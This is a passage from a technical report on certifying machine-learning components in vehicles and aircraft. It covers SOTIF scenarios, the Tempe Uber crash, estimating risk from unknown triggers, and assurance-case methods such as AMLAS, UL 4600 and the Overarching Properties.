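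Cofer argues that small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify up to level A if developers follow a full learning-assurance process and justify the absence of unintended behaviour by formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. He excludes networks that process images. EASA's initial limits, published the following year, exclude levels A and B for networks of any size.

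Collision avoidance is the best case for Cofer's position, because the lookup table provides a complete specification. To avoid relying on a network's accuracy, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, run simplified collision-avoidance networks on every point of the table's grid and store the correct advice wherever a network is wrong. The best designs get at least 97% of the entries right, so the table of exceptions is small. In flight, the system checks the exceptions first and the network second, so its advice matches the original table at every grid point.

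Real aircraft are usually between grid points, where that guarantee does not apply. An earlier version of the method, which Christensen and colleagues describe, used verifiers to cover the space between them. It divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and stored the table's advice for any box in which the verifiers could not confirm the network's advice. But it fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only encounters with no time left before the loss of vertical separation. Extending it to the full system would provide evidence for every input, which no test campaign can do. An authority would still need separate evidence that following the table's advice prevents collisions.

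## Evidence from driving scenarios: safety of the intended functionality

Engineers can check a collision-avoidance network against a table of correct advice, but nobody has such a table for city streets, so carmakers use driving scenarios. A scenario is a short sequence of events, such as a child running out from behind a parked van as a car approaches. Engineers list the scenarios that the car's sensors or software might not handle safely, test the car in them, and then search for any they missed. ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), provides a framework for this work.

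### Why carmakers needed a second standard

ISO 26262 assumes that a function is safe if it works as intended, and its measures prevent or control faults. They don't cover a neural network that runs exactly as built but overlooks a pedestrian in a camera image, perhaps because the sun is low. ISO (2022) acknowledges that such a weakness could be called a systematic fault, but treats it separately because it needs different remedies. In this example, a second sensor or a lower speed might help, but a fault detector would not.

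ISO 21448 covers functions that depend on understanding the surroundings through complex sensors and algorithms. It excludes cyberattacks, as well as airbags and stability control, for which the industry already has trusted tests. Its introduction lists causes of danger, such as failing to perceive the environment correctly, and describes them as particularly relevant to machine learning.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns crashed sensor firmware to ISO 26262, and fog or a dirty radar cover to ISO 21448. Some problems belong to both standards, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, because the crack is a hardware fault and the moisture comes from the weather.

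The standard began as a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full standard is ready. ISO (2019) aimed it mainly at emergency braking and level 1 and 2 driver assistance, in which the driver watches the road throughout. The full standard of June 2022 covers every level of automation, up to cars that never need a driver. It also reworks the definitions and adds a clause on monitoring cars in service. ISO has since decided to revise the standard, and began studying a working draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), on 3 July 2026.

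### Insufficiencies, triggers and misuse

A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the car's performance. A car may mishandle an unusual road sign because nobody included the sign in the specification, or it may detect a stopped lorry too late because its camera has a short range. These insufficiencies do no harm until a specific condition in a scenario, called a triggering condition, activates them.

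In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate recognition. The triggering condition is whatever in the scenario led to the mistake, perhaps the sign's position on a bend. Engineers can correct the insufficiency by changing the car, but they can usually avoid the triggering condition only by limiting where or when the car drives.

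Misuse means using the car in a way its maker did not intend, without tampering with it or trying to cause harm. ISO distinguishes two kinds. Direct misuse can itself trigger dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a highway function in a city and the car drives past a stop sign. Indirect misuse leaves the car's behaviour unchanged but makes the result worse. For example, a driver who falls asleep while supervising a level 2 system can no longer correct its steering errors.

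Carmakers have to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes drivers dozing off. A car may therefore have a second camera that watches the driver. An accident might then require two insufficiencies at once, each with its own trigger. For example, worn lane markings could cause the car to steer wrongly while sunglasses hide the driver's closed eyes from the second camera.

### From specification to service

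Engineers first describe the function, its operational design domain and its known limits. They then identify the hazards it could create at the level of the whole vehicle, such as braking for no reason, and set an acceptance criterion for each, which states how much risk is reasonable. The criterion may be a maximum number of accidents per kilometre, based on accident statistics, or it may come from a comparison with something drivers already cope with. For a lane-keeping system that sometimes steers when it shouldn't, ISO suggests comparing the push with a gust of side wind. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives an example for emergency braking that starts from field data on how often rear-end collisions happen without the system.

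Next, the engineers look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes a project that sorted triggers into five groups: the environment, the road and its surroundings, interference with communications, other road users, and the car's own behaviour. Triggers are harder to measure than to name, because before "heavy rain" can become a test condition, someone has to choose a unit, set limits, decide how to measure the true value and find statistics on how often it occurs.

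If the estimated risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, the engineers improve the car, restrict the function, have the car hand control to the driver in time, or make misuse harder. They then go back to the specification and repeat the analysis. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which follows the standard clause by clause, shows the same loop after every later step where the risk is found to be too high.

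Once the estimates look acceptable, the team plans its tests and sets validation targets. A validation target is a test result that would support the claim that the car meets an acceptance criterion, which concerns risk on the road. For example, the target might be a set number of hours of driving without dangerous behaviour. One criterion may need several targets.

The team first tests the scenarios it knows about, checking the sensors, the planning software, the brakes and steering, and then the complete car, in simulation and on tracks and roads. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how engineers derive triggering conditions from the operating domain, then scenarios, then test cases with pass and fail criteria based on the car's response. The team then looks for scenarios nobody has listed, often through long drives on public roads.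 Reviewers weigh all the results before recommending release, and the manufacturer keeps watching for new problems after the sale.

### Four kinds of scenario

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether they lead to dangerous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car brakes for a pedestrian at noon, as tests confirm | Area 2: the car brakes late in low sun, and engineers know it |
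| **Unknown** | Area 4: the car would handle the scenario, but nobody has considered it | Area 3: the car would fail, and nobody has considered it |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas. Testing a known hazardous scenario shows how serious it is, and a successful change to the car moves the scenario to area 1. Exploration moves scenarios out of the unknown areas, but the risk falls only when engineers act on what they find.

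Counting scenarios can also mislead. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes, citing the standard, that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. A car that fails in one common scenario may be more dangerous than one that fails in a thousand rare ones. Engineers can estimate the risk of each known scenario individually, but for unknown scenarios they need statistical tests on a sample of real driving.

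### Low sun, from trigger to validation target

Suppose a company is developing a driverless car for city streets. All the figures in this example are illustrative. The hazard is that the car fails to brake in time for a pedestrian. The company accepts at most one serious injury per 100 million kilometres from this hazard, and allots a tenth of that limit to failures caused by low sun. The limit for low sun is therefore one serious injury per billion kilometres, or 10⁻⁹ per kilometre.

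The triggering condition is a low sun almost straight ahead. The insufficiency is that glare makes the camera network detect pedestrians late. The engineers make four estimates.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians for whom the car must brake | 1 per 100 km |
| Share of these encounters with low sun ahead | 2% |
| Share of those in which the camera network is too late | 5% |
| Share of late detections that lead to serious injury | 10% |

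The estimated rate is

0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per kilometre,

which is a thousand times the limit.

The car can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, so the engineers make it slow down from 50 to 20 km/h whenever the sun is in the dangerous zone. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 2 metres from 20 km/h. The share of detections that come too late therefore falls from 5% to 1%, and the rate falls to 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is still 200 times the limit. The engineers then add a lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser light. To meet the limit, the lidar may miss no more than one in 200 of the pedestrians that the camera detects too late.

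Together, the two sensors may fail in no more than one out of 20,000 low-sun encounters. By the rule of three, the team would need 60,000 such encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the sensors meet this limit. The car has one such encounter every 5,000 kilometres, so the validation target would be 300 million kilometres of ordinary driving.

If the sensors fail independently, testers only have to show that the lidar misses no more than one in 200 low-sun pedestrians of any kind, which takes 600 encounters without a miss. A test track could supply those in a few weeks. Confirming the camera's 1% figure would take a test of similar size. The standard permits lower validation targets for insufficiencies that cause harm only in combination, provided they are independent, according to a passage reproduced in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based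 RAG* (2025).

But a person in a dark coat may reflect little laser light and also be hard for the camera to see in the glare. Suppose the lidar misses one in 20 of the pedestrians that the camera misses, and nobody else. The risk is then ten times the limit, but the lidar misses only one low-sun pedestrian in 2,000, so it has about a 74% chance of passing the 600-encounter test.

The 2% figure can also understate the risk. If a low sun occupies 2% of driving time but coincides with children walking to school, it may account for 4% of pedestrian encounters, which would make the risk twice what the driving time suggests. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* notes that the standard requires engineers to account for this dependence before they argue that a scenario's rarity makes its risk low.

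### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, and there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car's software did from the system's own records. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

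| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
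| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Several design choices made this failure fatal. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore treated the woman, who was walking steadily across the road, as a new object after each change. It treated anything classified as "other" as stationary, and predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Even if the software had recognised her as a pedestrian, it would not have assigned her a goal, because she was not at a crosswalk, although it could still have predicted from her movement that she would cross.

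The lost history mattered because a correct prediction at 2.5 seconds would have been just early enough for the car to stop. The car was then roughly 46 metres away, and its stopping distance was about 42 metres, calculated from the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake.

When the software recognised the danger, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. The software then suppressed braking for one second, as designed, to check the hazard or let the operator take over, but it did not alert the operator. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, a legitimate worry since needless hard braking is also a SOTIF hazard. The software was also designed not to brake hard if it could no longer avoid a crash within its limits. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact,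 and the car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. Stopping from 43 mph at that rate takes about 21 metres, not counting the time for the brakes to build up, so immediate full braking might have nearly stopped the car.

Uber relied on the operator to cover these limitations. She was looking down at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak measures against operator complacency among the contributing factors. Her distraction was what ISO calls indirect misuse, and it was very foreseeable. Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, without fully replacing them.

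A SOTIF analysis would probably have caught much of this. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so the scenario belonged in area 2. The combination of a pedestrian, a bicycle and an unstable classification is harder to foresee, but a reviewer who asked what happens when a classification changes could have found the loss of history without thinking of a bicycle. This judgement relies on hindsight. The first SOTIF specification appeared ten months after the crash, and even the current standard applies to production cars, not prototypes.

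Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history and to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Fortune (2019) reported that, according to Uber, the new software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence about one scenario, by then the best-known hazardous one in the industry, but little evidence about the scenarios Uber had still not found.

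### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for learned components

ISO 21448 applies mainly at the level of the car and its functions. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither it nor ISO 26262 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a specification for the parts of a car that use artificial intelligence. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of those parts and ISO 21448 to cover their functional insufficiencies. It leaves hazard analysis to the existing vehicle-level standards and applies once engineers have assigned a safety requirement to a learned component.

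Different ISO documents can apply to different parts of the same system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, places the trained model under ISO/PAS 8800 and the conventional program that prepares its inputs under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 is largely irrelevant there because the system has no complex sensors, but all three documents apply to a pedestrian detector.

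Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers turn the car's safety requirements into requirements on the component. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources for these requirements, including safety analyses, the definition of the component's inputs, and insufficiencies found in operation. In the low-sun example, "detect pedestrians in time" would become a maximum share of late detections at specified sun angles.

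The specification sets out a separate life cycle for data. Engineers analyse how a dataset could make the component unsafe, write requirements for it, design and build it, check it against the requirements, validate it, and maintain it while the car is in service. The specification also covers retraining, with new validation and approval before the new version reaches cars. Much of this resembles EASA's learning assurance, but EASA gives applicants numbered objectives, while ISO concentrates on principles for building an argument specific to each project. ISO considers AI applications too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements on the process or the product.

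*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) derives a requirement for training data from a driving hazard. As a car passes a row of parked vehicles, a pedestrian steps out from between them. The car's specification did not mention hidden areas, so the car cannot predict what a person in one will do. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in a hidden area. If learned models are used for perception and decision-making, one resulting requirement is that the training data must contain labelled hidden areas.

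A reviewer can check that requirement and trace it back to the hazard, but it does not specify how many labelled areas are enough or how well the trained model must respond to them. The study omits risk figures because its purpose is only to show how the two levels of analysis fit together.

ISO is now turning the specification into a series of full standards. It received a proposal for the part on definitions in March 2026 and registered the part on general requirements on 7 October (ISO, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, 2026). DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) describes a separate project, begun in June, to produce a technical report with worked applications. These could help carmakers, because most published examples are still small.

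### Recent studies of learned driving systems

Recent research has tried to make triggering conditions measurable. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested how much sensor noise a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and text into driving plans, could tolerate. A single noise limit for all driving could be no higher than 50 on the study's scale, which was stricter than necessary in four of the six scenarios tested. The study therefore sets a limit for each scenario.

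It also sorts the resulting errors into six bands, because two disturbances can cause the same average error in the planned path even if one produces many small deviations and the other a few large ones. A scenario passes only if the noise stays within its limit and the share of errors in the two worst bands stays within a budget. This reflects risk much better than an average does. However, a car could use the looser limits only if it reliably recognised which scenario it was in, which would also need evidence.

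Other researchers generate the scenarios by computer. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines 21 driving behaviours with the conditions of the operating domain to produce families of tests with pass and fail criteria. The paper suggests that the share of behaviours covered could be one input to a coverage argument. It leaves for future work using the same scheme to identify which behaviours a fleet's driving records contain.

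*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes rare layouts, such as narrow or cluttered passages, and runs them in a simulator. It counts a scenario as a triggering condition if the system breaks a safety limit at any point during the run. ISO defines the trigger more narrowly, as a specific condition within a scenario. A failed run shows that something in a cluttered passage caused the failure, but to fix the system, engineers still have to identify the cause by varying the clutter, the light and the width one at a time, much as researchers traced TaxiNet's afternoon failures to the aircraft's own shadow.

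*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) shifts part of the responsibility for safety from the learned component to a run-time monitor. It treats the monitor as an ISO 26262 safety mechanism that must detect the network's failures and bring the car to a safe state. The monitor's records also provide evidence for ISO/PAS 8800. Like DARPA's monitors, this one works only for failures it can recognise, and it has little information about a pedestrian whom no sensor has registered.

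### Estimating what nobody has found

The main objection to ISO 21448 is that its hardest requirement concerns unknown scenarios. Engineers can test a car in low sun, but they cannot list hazards they have not yet identified. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard sets no limits on the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk and lets the manufacturer choose among them.

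*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that the search may never make a car much safer if triggers have a "heavy tail", meaning that much of the risk comes from a huge number of very rare ones. For example, two cars might each behave dangerously once per million kilometres. The first has ten triggers that each occur once per 10 million kilometres, and the second has 10,000 triggers that each occur once per 10 billion. If both cars drive 10 million kilometres and engineers fix every problem they see, the first car will have met about 63% of its triggers, and fixing them removes the same share of its risk. The second will have met about ten of its 10,000 triggers, so its risk falls by about 0.1%.

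The Good-Turing estimator can tell these cars apart. Statisticians developed it to estimate how likely the next observation is to be of a kind never seen before, such as a new species. The estimate is

(kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

For the cars, engineers can instead divide the number of triggers seen exactly once by the kilometres driven. The first car will on average have met 3.7 of its triggers exactly once, which gives a remaining rate of 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ per kilometre and matches the 37% of its risk that is left. Nearly all of the second car's ten triggers will have appeared exactly once, which gives a rate of about 10⁻⁶ per kilometre and correctly indicates that the fixes have removed almost none of its risk.

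In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea to conditions seen too rarely to support reliable performance. They tested it on data from wearable motion sensors and on hospital records, not on driving. When they counted fewer than five examples as too few, about 95% of the probability in both cases lay in poorly covered conditions.

That figure depends heavily on how finely the researchers divided the conditions. In one collection of 1,533 sensor recordings, they distinguished 14 conditions by activity alone, 44 after adding the sensor's tilt, and 78 after adding the intensity of movement. The share of conditions with too few examples rose each time. The hospital data covered only 275 admissions, sorted by detailed diagnosis code, so most codes were bound to be rare. Carmakers must also choose how finely to divide triggers. They have seen glare many times, but if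 they count every combination of sun angle, road surface and clothing as a separate trigger, they have seen almost all of them once or never.

Like a simple count of failures, the estimator also needs billions of kilometres of driving to support a limit of 10⁻⁹ per kilometre. After 10 million kilometres, its lowest estimate above zero is 10⁻⁷ per kilometre, which comes from a single trigger seen once. It depends on somebody noticing each dangerous event as well. If a car passes close to a cyclist whom no sensor detected, the car's records may not show the event.

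Some methods look for unlisted triggers in the data. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) searches recorded scenes for relations that are statistically significant at a chosen level, and models them as new triggering conditions. This could reveal that a detector does badly near wet tram rails. But a search through 1,000 unrelated patterns at the 5% level would flag about 50 by chance, so engineers have to confirm each finding with new tests.

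Others calculate the total risk from a model. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) combines the limits of a car's perception with the frequency of hazards at junctions to estimate the probability of accidents of different severity. It found that some inputs hardly affected the result while others needed careful attention, which helps a team decide what to measure. Such a model includes only the hazards that someone put into it. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a framework by Edward Schwalb that instead uses Bayesian updating to gradually tighten a bound on the remaining risk as results come in. Early in testing, the bound relies heavily on the initial beliefs.

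*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that, for level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into performance figures for components but doesn't say clearly how to do this. The low-sun example shows the difficulty, because the company allotted a tenth of its acceptable risk to low sun and nothing in the calculation justified that share. If the company allots all of the acceptable risk to known triggers, it also leaves no allowance for unknown ones.

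For this reason, *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* describes monitoring in service as essential, alongside improvement during development. A fleet covers far more road than any test programme. If 10,000 of the heavy-tailed cars each drove 15,000 kilometres a year, they would behave dangerously about 150 times in the first year. Fixing the problem behind each of those events would remove 1.5% of the risk, and the manufacturer would have discovered each problem only after a car behaved dangerously on a public road.

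## Arguments that join the evidence: assurance cases

Every kind of evidence described so far depends on some other kind. A proof covers every input in a region, but engineers need real data to show that the region includes what the camera will see. A clean test record supports a claimed failure rate only if the test conditions resemble those in service. A run-time monitor helps only if the vehicle can stop after the alarm.

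Engineers record these dependencies in an assurance case, often called a safety case. It starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a test report, a proof or another document to support it directly. Many companies draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with boxes for the claims, the reasons for dividing them, the evidence, and the assumptions and conditions of use.

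### A case for an obstacle detector

Suppose a driverless tug pulls baggage carts around an airport, and a neural network detects people in the tug's camera images. The table shows one branch of the tug's assurance case, from the top claim to a test report. The figures are invented.

| Part of the case | Content | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The tug is acceptably safe for people on the apron in daylight | Ground staff also use it after dark |
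| Assumption | The tug stops within 8 metres from full speed | On wet paint it needs 11 metres |
| Claim about the detector | It misses no more than one person in 1,000 at 10 metres | Analysts set this limit for 10 encounters a day, but the tug has 500 |
| Argument | 3,000 independent encounters without a miss establish the limit with 95% confidence | The same 30 people took part in all 3,000 |
| Evidence | A test report records 3,000 encounters and no misses | Testers used the network before engineers converted it for the tug's computer |

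The test report could be accurate and still not support the claim. If detection depends mainly on a person's height and clothing, the test had only about 30 independent trials. By the rule of three, the detector could miss one person in ten. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes this kind of doubt, an undercutting defeater, from a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe the claim is false. A second test in which the detector missed 20 people out of 1,000 would be a rebutting defeater. Testers can answer the first doubt by testing with more people, but the second requires engineers to improve the detector or give it an easier job.

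### Matching evidence to claims

NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list the evidence that might support such a case for an aircraft in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*. They start from the claims that a learned component contributes correctly and consistently to the aircraft's functions and that it does not help cause a dangerous failure. Both depend on narrower claims about the model and its data.

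| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The operational design domain is valid and complete | Links from its parameters to the system's requirements; safety analysis of usage scenarios | Conditions that nobody listed |
| The data suit the task | Coverage of the domain; comparison of distributions; label checks | What the network learned from the data |
| The model generalises | Error on independent test data, compared with error on the training data | Service conditions that differ from the test |
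| The model is robust | Proofs for small changes to the input; stress tests in simulation | Larger, realistic changes |
| The installed version behaves like the original | Repeated tests after conversion | Faults that the tests miss |
| Unsuitable inputs do no harm | Input filters, run-time monitors and a backup | Inputs that the monitor does not recognise |

Agogino and colleagues define evidence as a record together with a verifiable factual statement. A folder of runway images becomes evidence only when somebody adds a statement such as "every combination of light and surface in the domain has at least 50 images". A reviewer can then count the images and ask why 50 is enough.

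The NASA report does not specify how much evidence is enough for a component of a given criticality, or how to determine that criticality. It is therefore more useful for finding missing kinds of evidence than for deciding whether the evidence is strong enough.

### AMLAS: a case for one component

The University of York's method is more detailed about the argument itself. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides argument templates with blanks for the details of a particular component. Developers work through six stages and fill in a template at the end of each. They often have to go back to an earlier stage, for example when a failed test shows that they need more data.

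*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the stages with a stop-sign detector for a driverless car.

| Stage | What developers argue | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements that the car's designers gave it | Detect a sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres; report a false one in less than 1% |
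| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model keep the intent of the first ones | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove signs not used in the UK from German images; add synthetic heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | The type of model, its settings and the training process are appropriate | Choose among candidates by weighing missed signs against false ones |
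| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that its developers have not seen | Increase the fog until the model fails |
| 6. Deployment | The model still meets the requirements in the car | Repeat the tests after converting the model to lighter software |

The second stage translates a requirement about driving into a score that developers can calculate, and the example shows how this can go wrong. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Average precision is the average of the precision over all levels of recall from 0 to 1. Suppose every report is correct up to a recall of 90%, and the detector cannot find the remaining signs at any setting. Its average precision is

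0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90.

The detector passes the second-stage requirement but misses 10% of signs, twice what the first stage allows. Paterson and colleagues do require developers to show that their chosen score satisfies all the original requirements. The template has a separate claim for this, so a reviewer who thought of the counterexample would know which claim it refutes.

Developers could also misread the results of Stage 5. Hawkins and colleagues want independent testers to collect verification data intended to break the model, and to hide the data from the developers. Such data are good for finding defeaters, but they over-represent difficult cases, so the model's score on them does not estimate its failure rate in service.

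AMLAS also assumes that the car's safety analysts gave the component the right requirements. If they overlooked a hazard, developers could complete all six stages without noticing. Paterson and colleagues therefore say developers should combine AMLAS with standards for the whole system, such as ISO 21448. AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, with training finished before deployment.

### AMLAS in use

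Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete AMLAS case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, along with the system's code. They believe it was the first full application of AMLAS by people other than its creators. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, in a deliberately small operational design domain, yet its safety case was large. AMLAS calls for 34 documents and other items of evidence.

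Borg and colleagues learned that simulated training data are particularly limited as a source of negative examples (images without a pedestrian), because real streets contain many things that nobody modelled and that a network could mistake for a person. They also found that the formula for choosing the best model involves important trade-offs, such as how many false alarms to accept for each extra pedestrian detected, so the whole team has to agree on it. An explicit assurance case helps because, without one, a single programmer might decide a safety question while writing the scoring function.

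Paterson and colleagues describe several other applications. For a system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis, the first two stages were the hardest, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what made a treatment unsafe. Clinical use of a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer revealed a hazard its designers had not identified. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team then returned to the original hazard analysis. Tests against the old requirements might have missed the problem, because the requirements did not mention it.

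These applications show that engineers can follow the method and that it makes them discuss questions they might have skipped. The applications include no comparison of the resulting safety decisions with decisions made without an assurance case. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating AMLAS through case studies and expect qualitative results.

### UL 4600: assessing the case for a whole vehicle

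AMLAS helps developers write the assurance case for a component, while UL 4600, from the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories, helps an assessor judge the case for a complete autonomous product. UL 4600 first appeared in April 2020, and the current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its revisions address autonomous trucks.

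The standard requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, from risk analysis and software tools to maintenance and the supply chain. These lists can help a company notice hazards outside its engineers' usual work, such as a mechanic fitting a replacement camera at the wrong angle. The standard gives criteria for assessing a case but does not prescribe its form, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. "We're not standardizing the product," said Phil Koopman, chief technology officer of Edge Case Research, in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

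The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard* noted that the standard's first edition set no pass-or-fail safety criteria and no benchmarks for road tests. Two companies could therefore follow it but set different limits on acceptable risk, each supported by its own argument. This flexibility suits a new technology, but it relies heavily on the assessor's judgement.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes as a way to keep validating the case once the system is in service. For the airport tug, one indicator could be the number of people the detector misses at 10 metres. If the tugs record 60 misses in 20,000 encounters, the rate is three in 1,000 and the original claim is false, even if nobody was hurt. The company can then act before an accident, provided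 another sensor recorded the people the detector missed. People update this kind of case when they review the results, whereas a computer updates the dynamic assurance cases in DARPA's program during a mission.

Carmakers can combine UL 4600 with other standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) pairs it with ISO 5083, which covers automated driving, on the grounds that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for highly automated cars.

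### Overarching Properties: intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA and NASA are considering a shorter list of things to prove as the basis for an alternative means of compliance. The Overarching Properties are three claims that an applicant would have to establish:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want from the product.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
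- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the specification does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Trace links help to show innocuity in conventional software, but not in a trained network. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), which came from FAA-sponsored research at GE, proposes a substitute. Engineers list every way the network could contribute to a hazard, including ordinary wrong answers. They write a requirement to address each one, either for the component or for the system that uses its output.

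Paul and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. Each of three cameras feeds a separate network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. An input filter in front of each network is meant to reject unsuitable images, and a flight-management computer compares the three estimates. A wrong answer could be catastrophic, so they assume level A, which EASA would not currently accept for a learned component.

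The network was an existing one, trained on about 179,000 simulated images, each reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. Its average squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the other test conditions. To reduce such errors, one requirement is that the training data must include all known natural variations that can affect the output. Another requirement is that the flight-management computer must announce a failure if all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

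The second requirement would not catch an error that all three networks share, such as one caused by darkness. In one of the scenarios that Paul and colleagues consider, nobody is supervising, so an announcement would also need an automatic response to keep the aircraft on the runway.

The innocuity argument has a more general gap. Paul and colleagues reason that if every identified failure has a mitigation, no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact. This follows only if they have identified every failure, which they concede in a footnote is hard to prove for systems operating in the real world. They present the requirements as examples and do not assess their quality. The report therefore offers a structure for a level A argument but does not show that a network could satisfy it. Paul and colleagues list the unsolved problems, including how to define an unsuitable image, how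 to test whether complex data are representative and how to quantify a network's chance of failure.

Engineers have also applied the properties to conventional products, such as an auxiliary power unit and software that keeps a drone inside a set area. These examples are better evidence that the properties are workable in general than that they solve the problem of certifying learned components.

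### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case had failed to deal with the fire risk. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. The review also criticised the independent adviser, QinetiQ, for approving work it had not properly checked.

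Nancy Leveson, a system-safety researcher at MIT, argued in 2011 that the format encourages this mistake. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She proposed that analysts instead try to show that the system is unsafe. She also objected that advocates had published little evidence that safety cases work. The applications described above do not supply that evidence, because they test whether engineers can write a safety case, not whether reviewers make better decisions with one.

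Another problem is that a case rarely says how confident a reader should be in its conclusion. Suppose an argument needs ten premises, and an expert is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten premises are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

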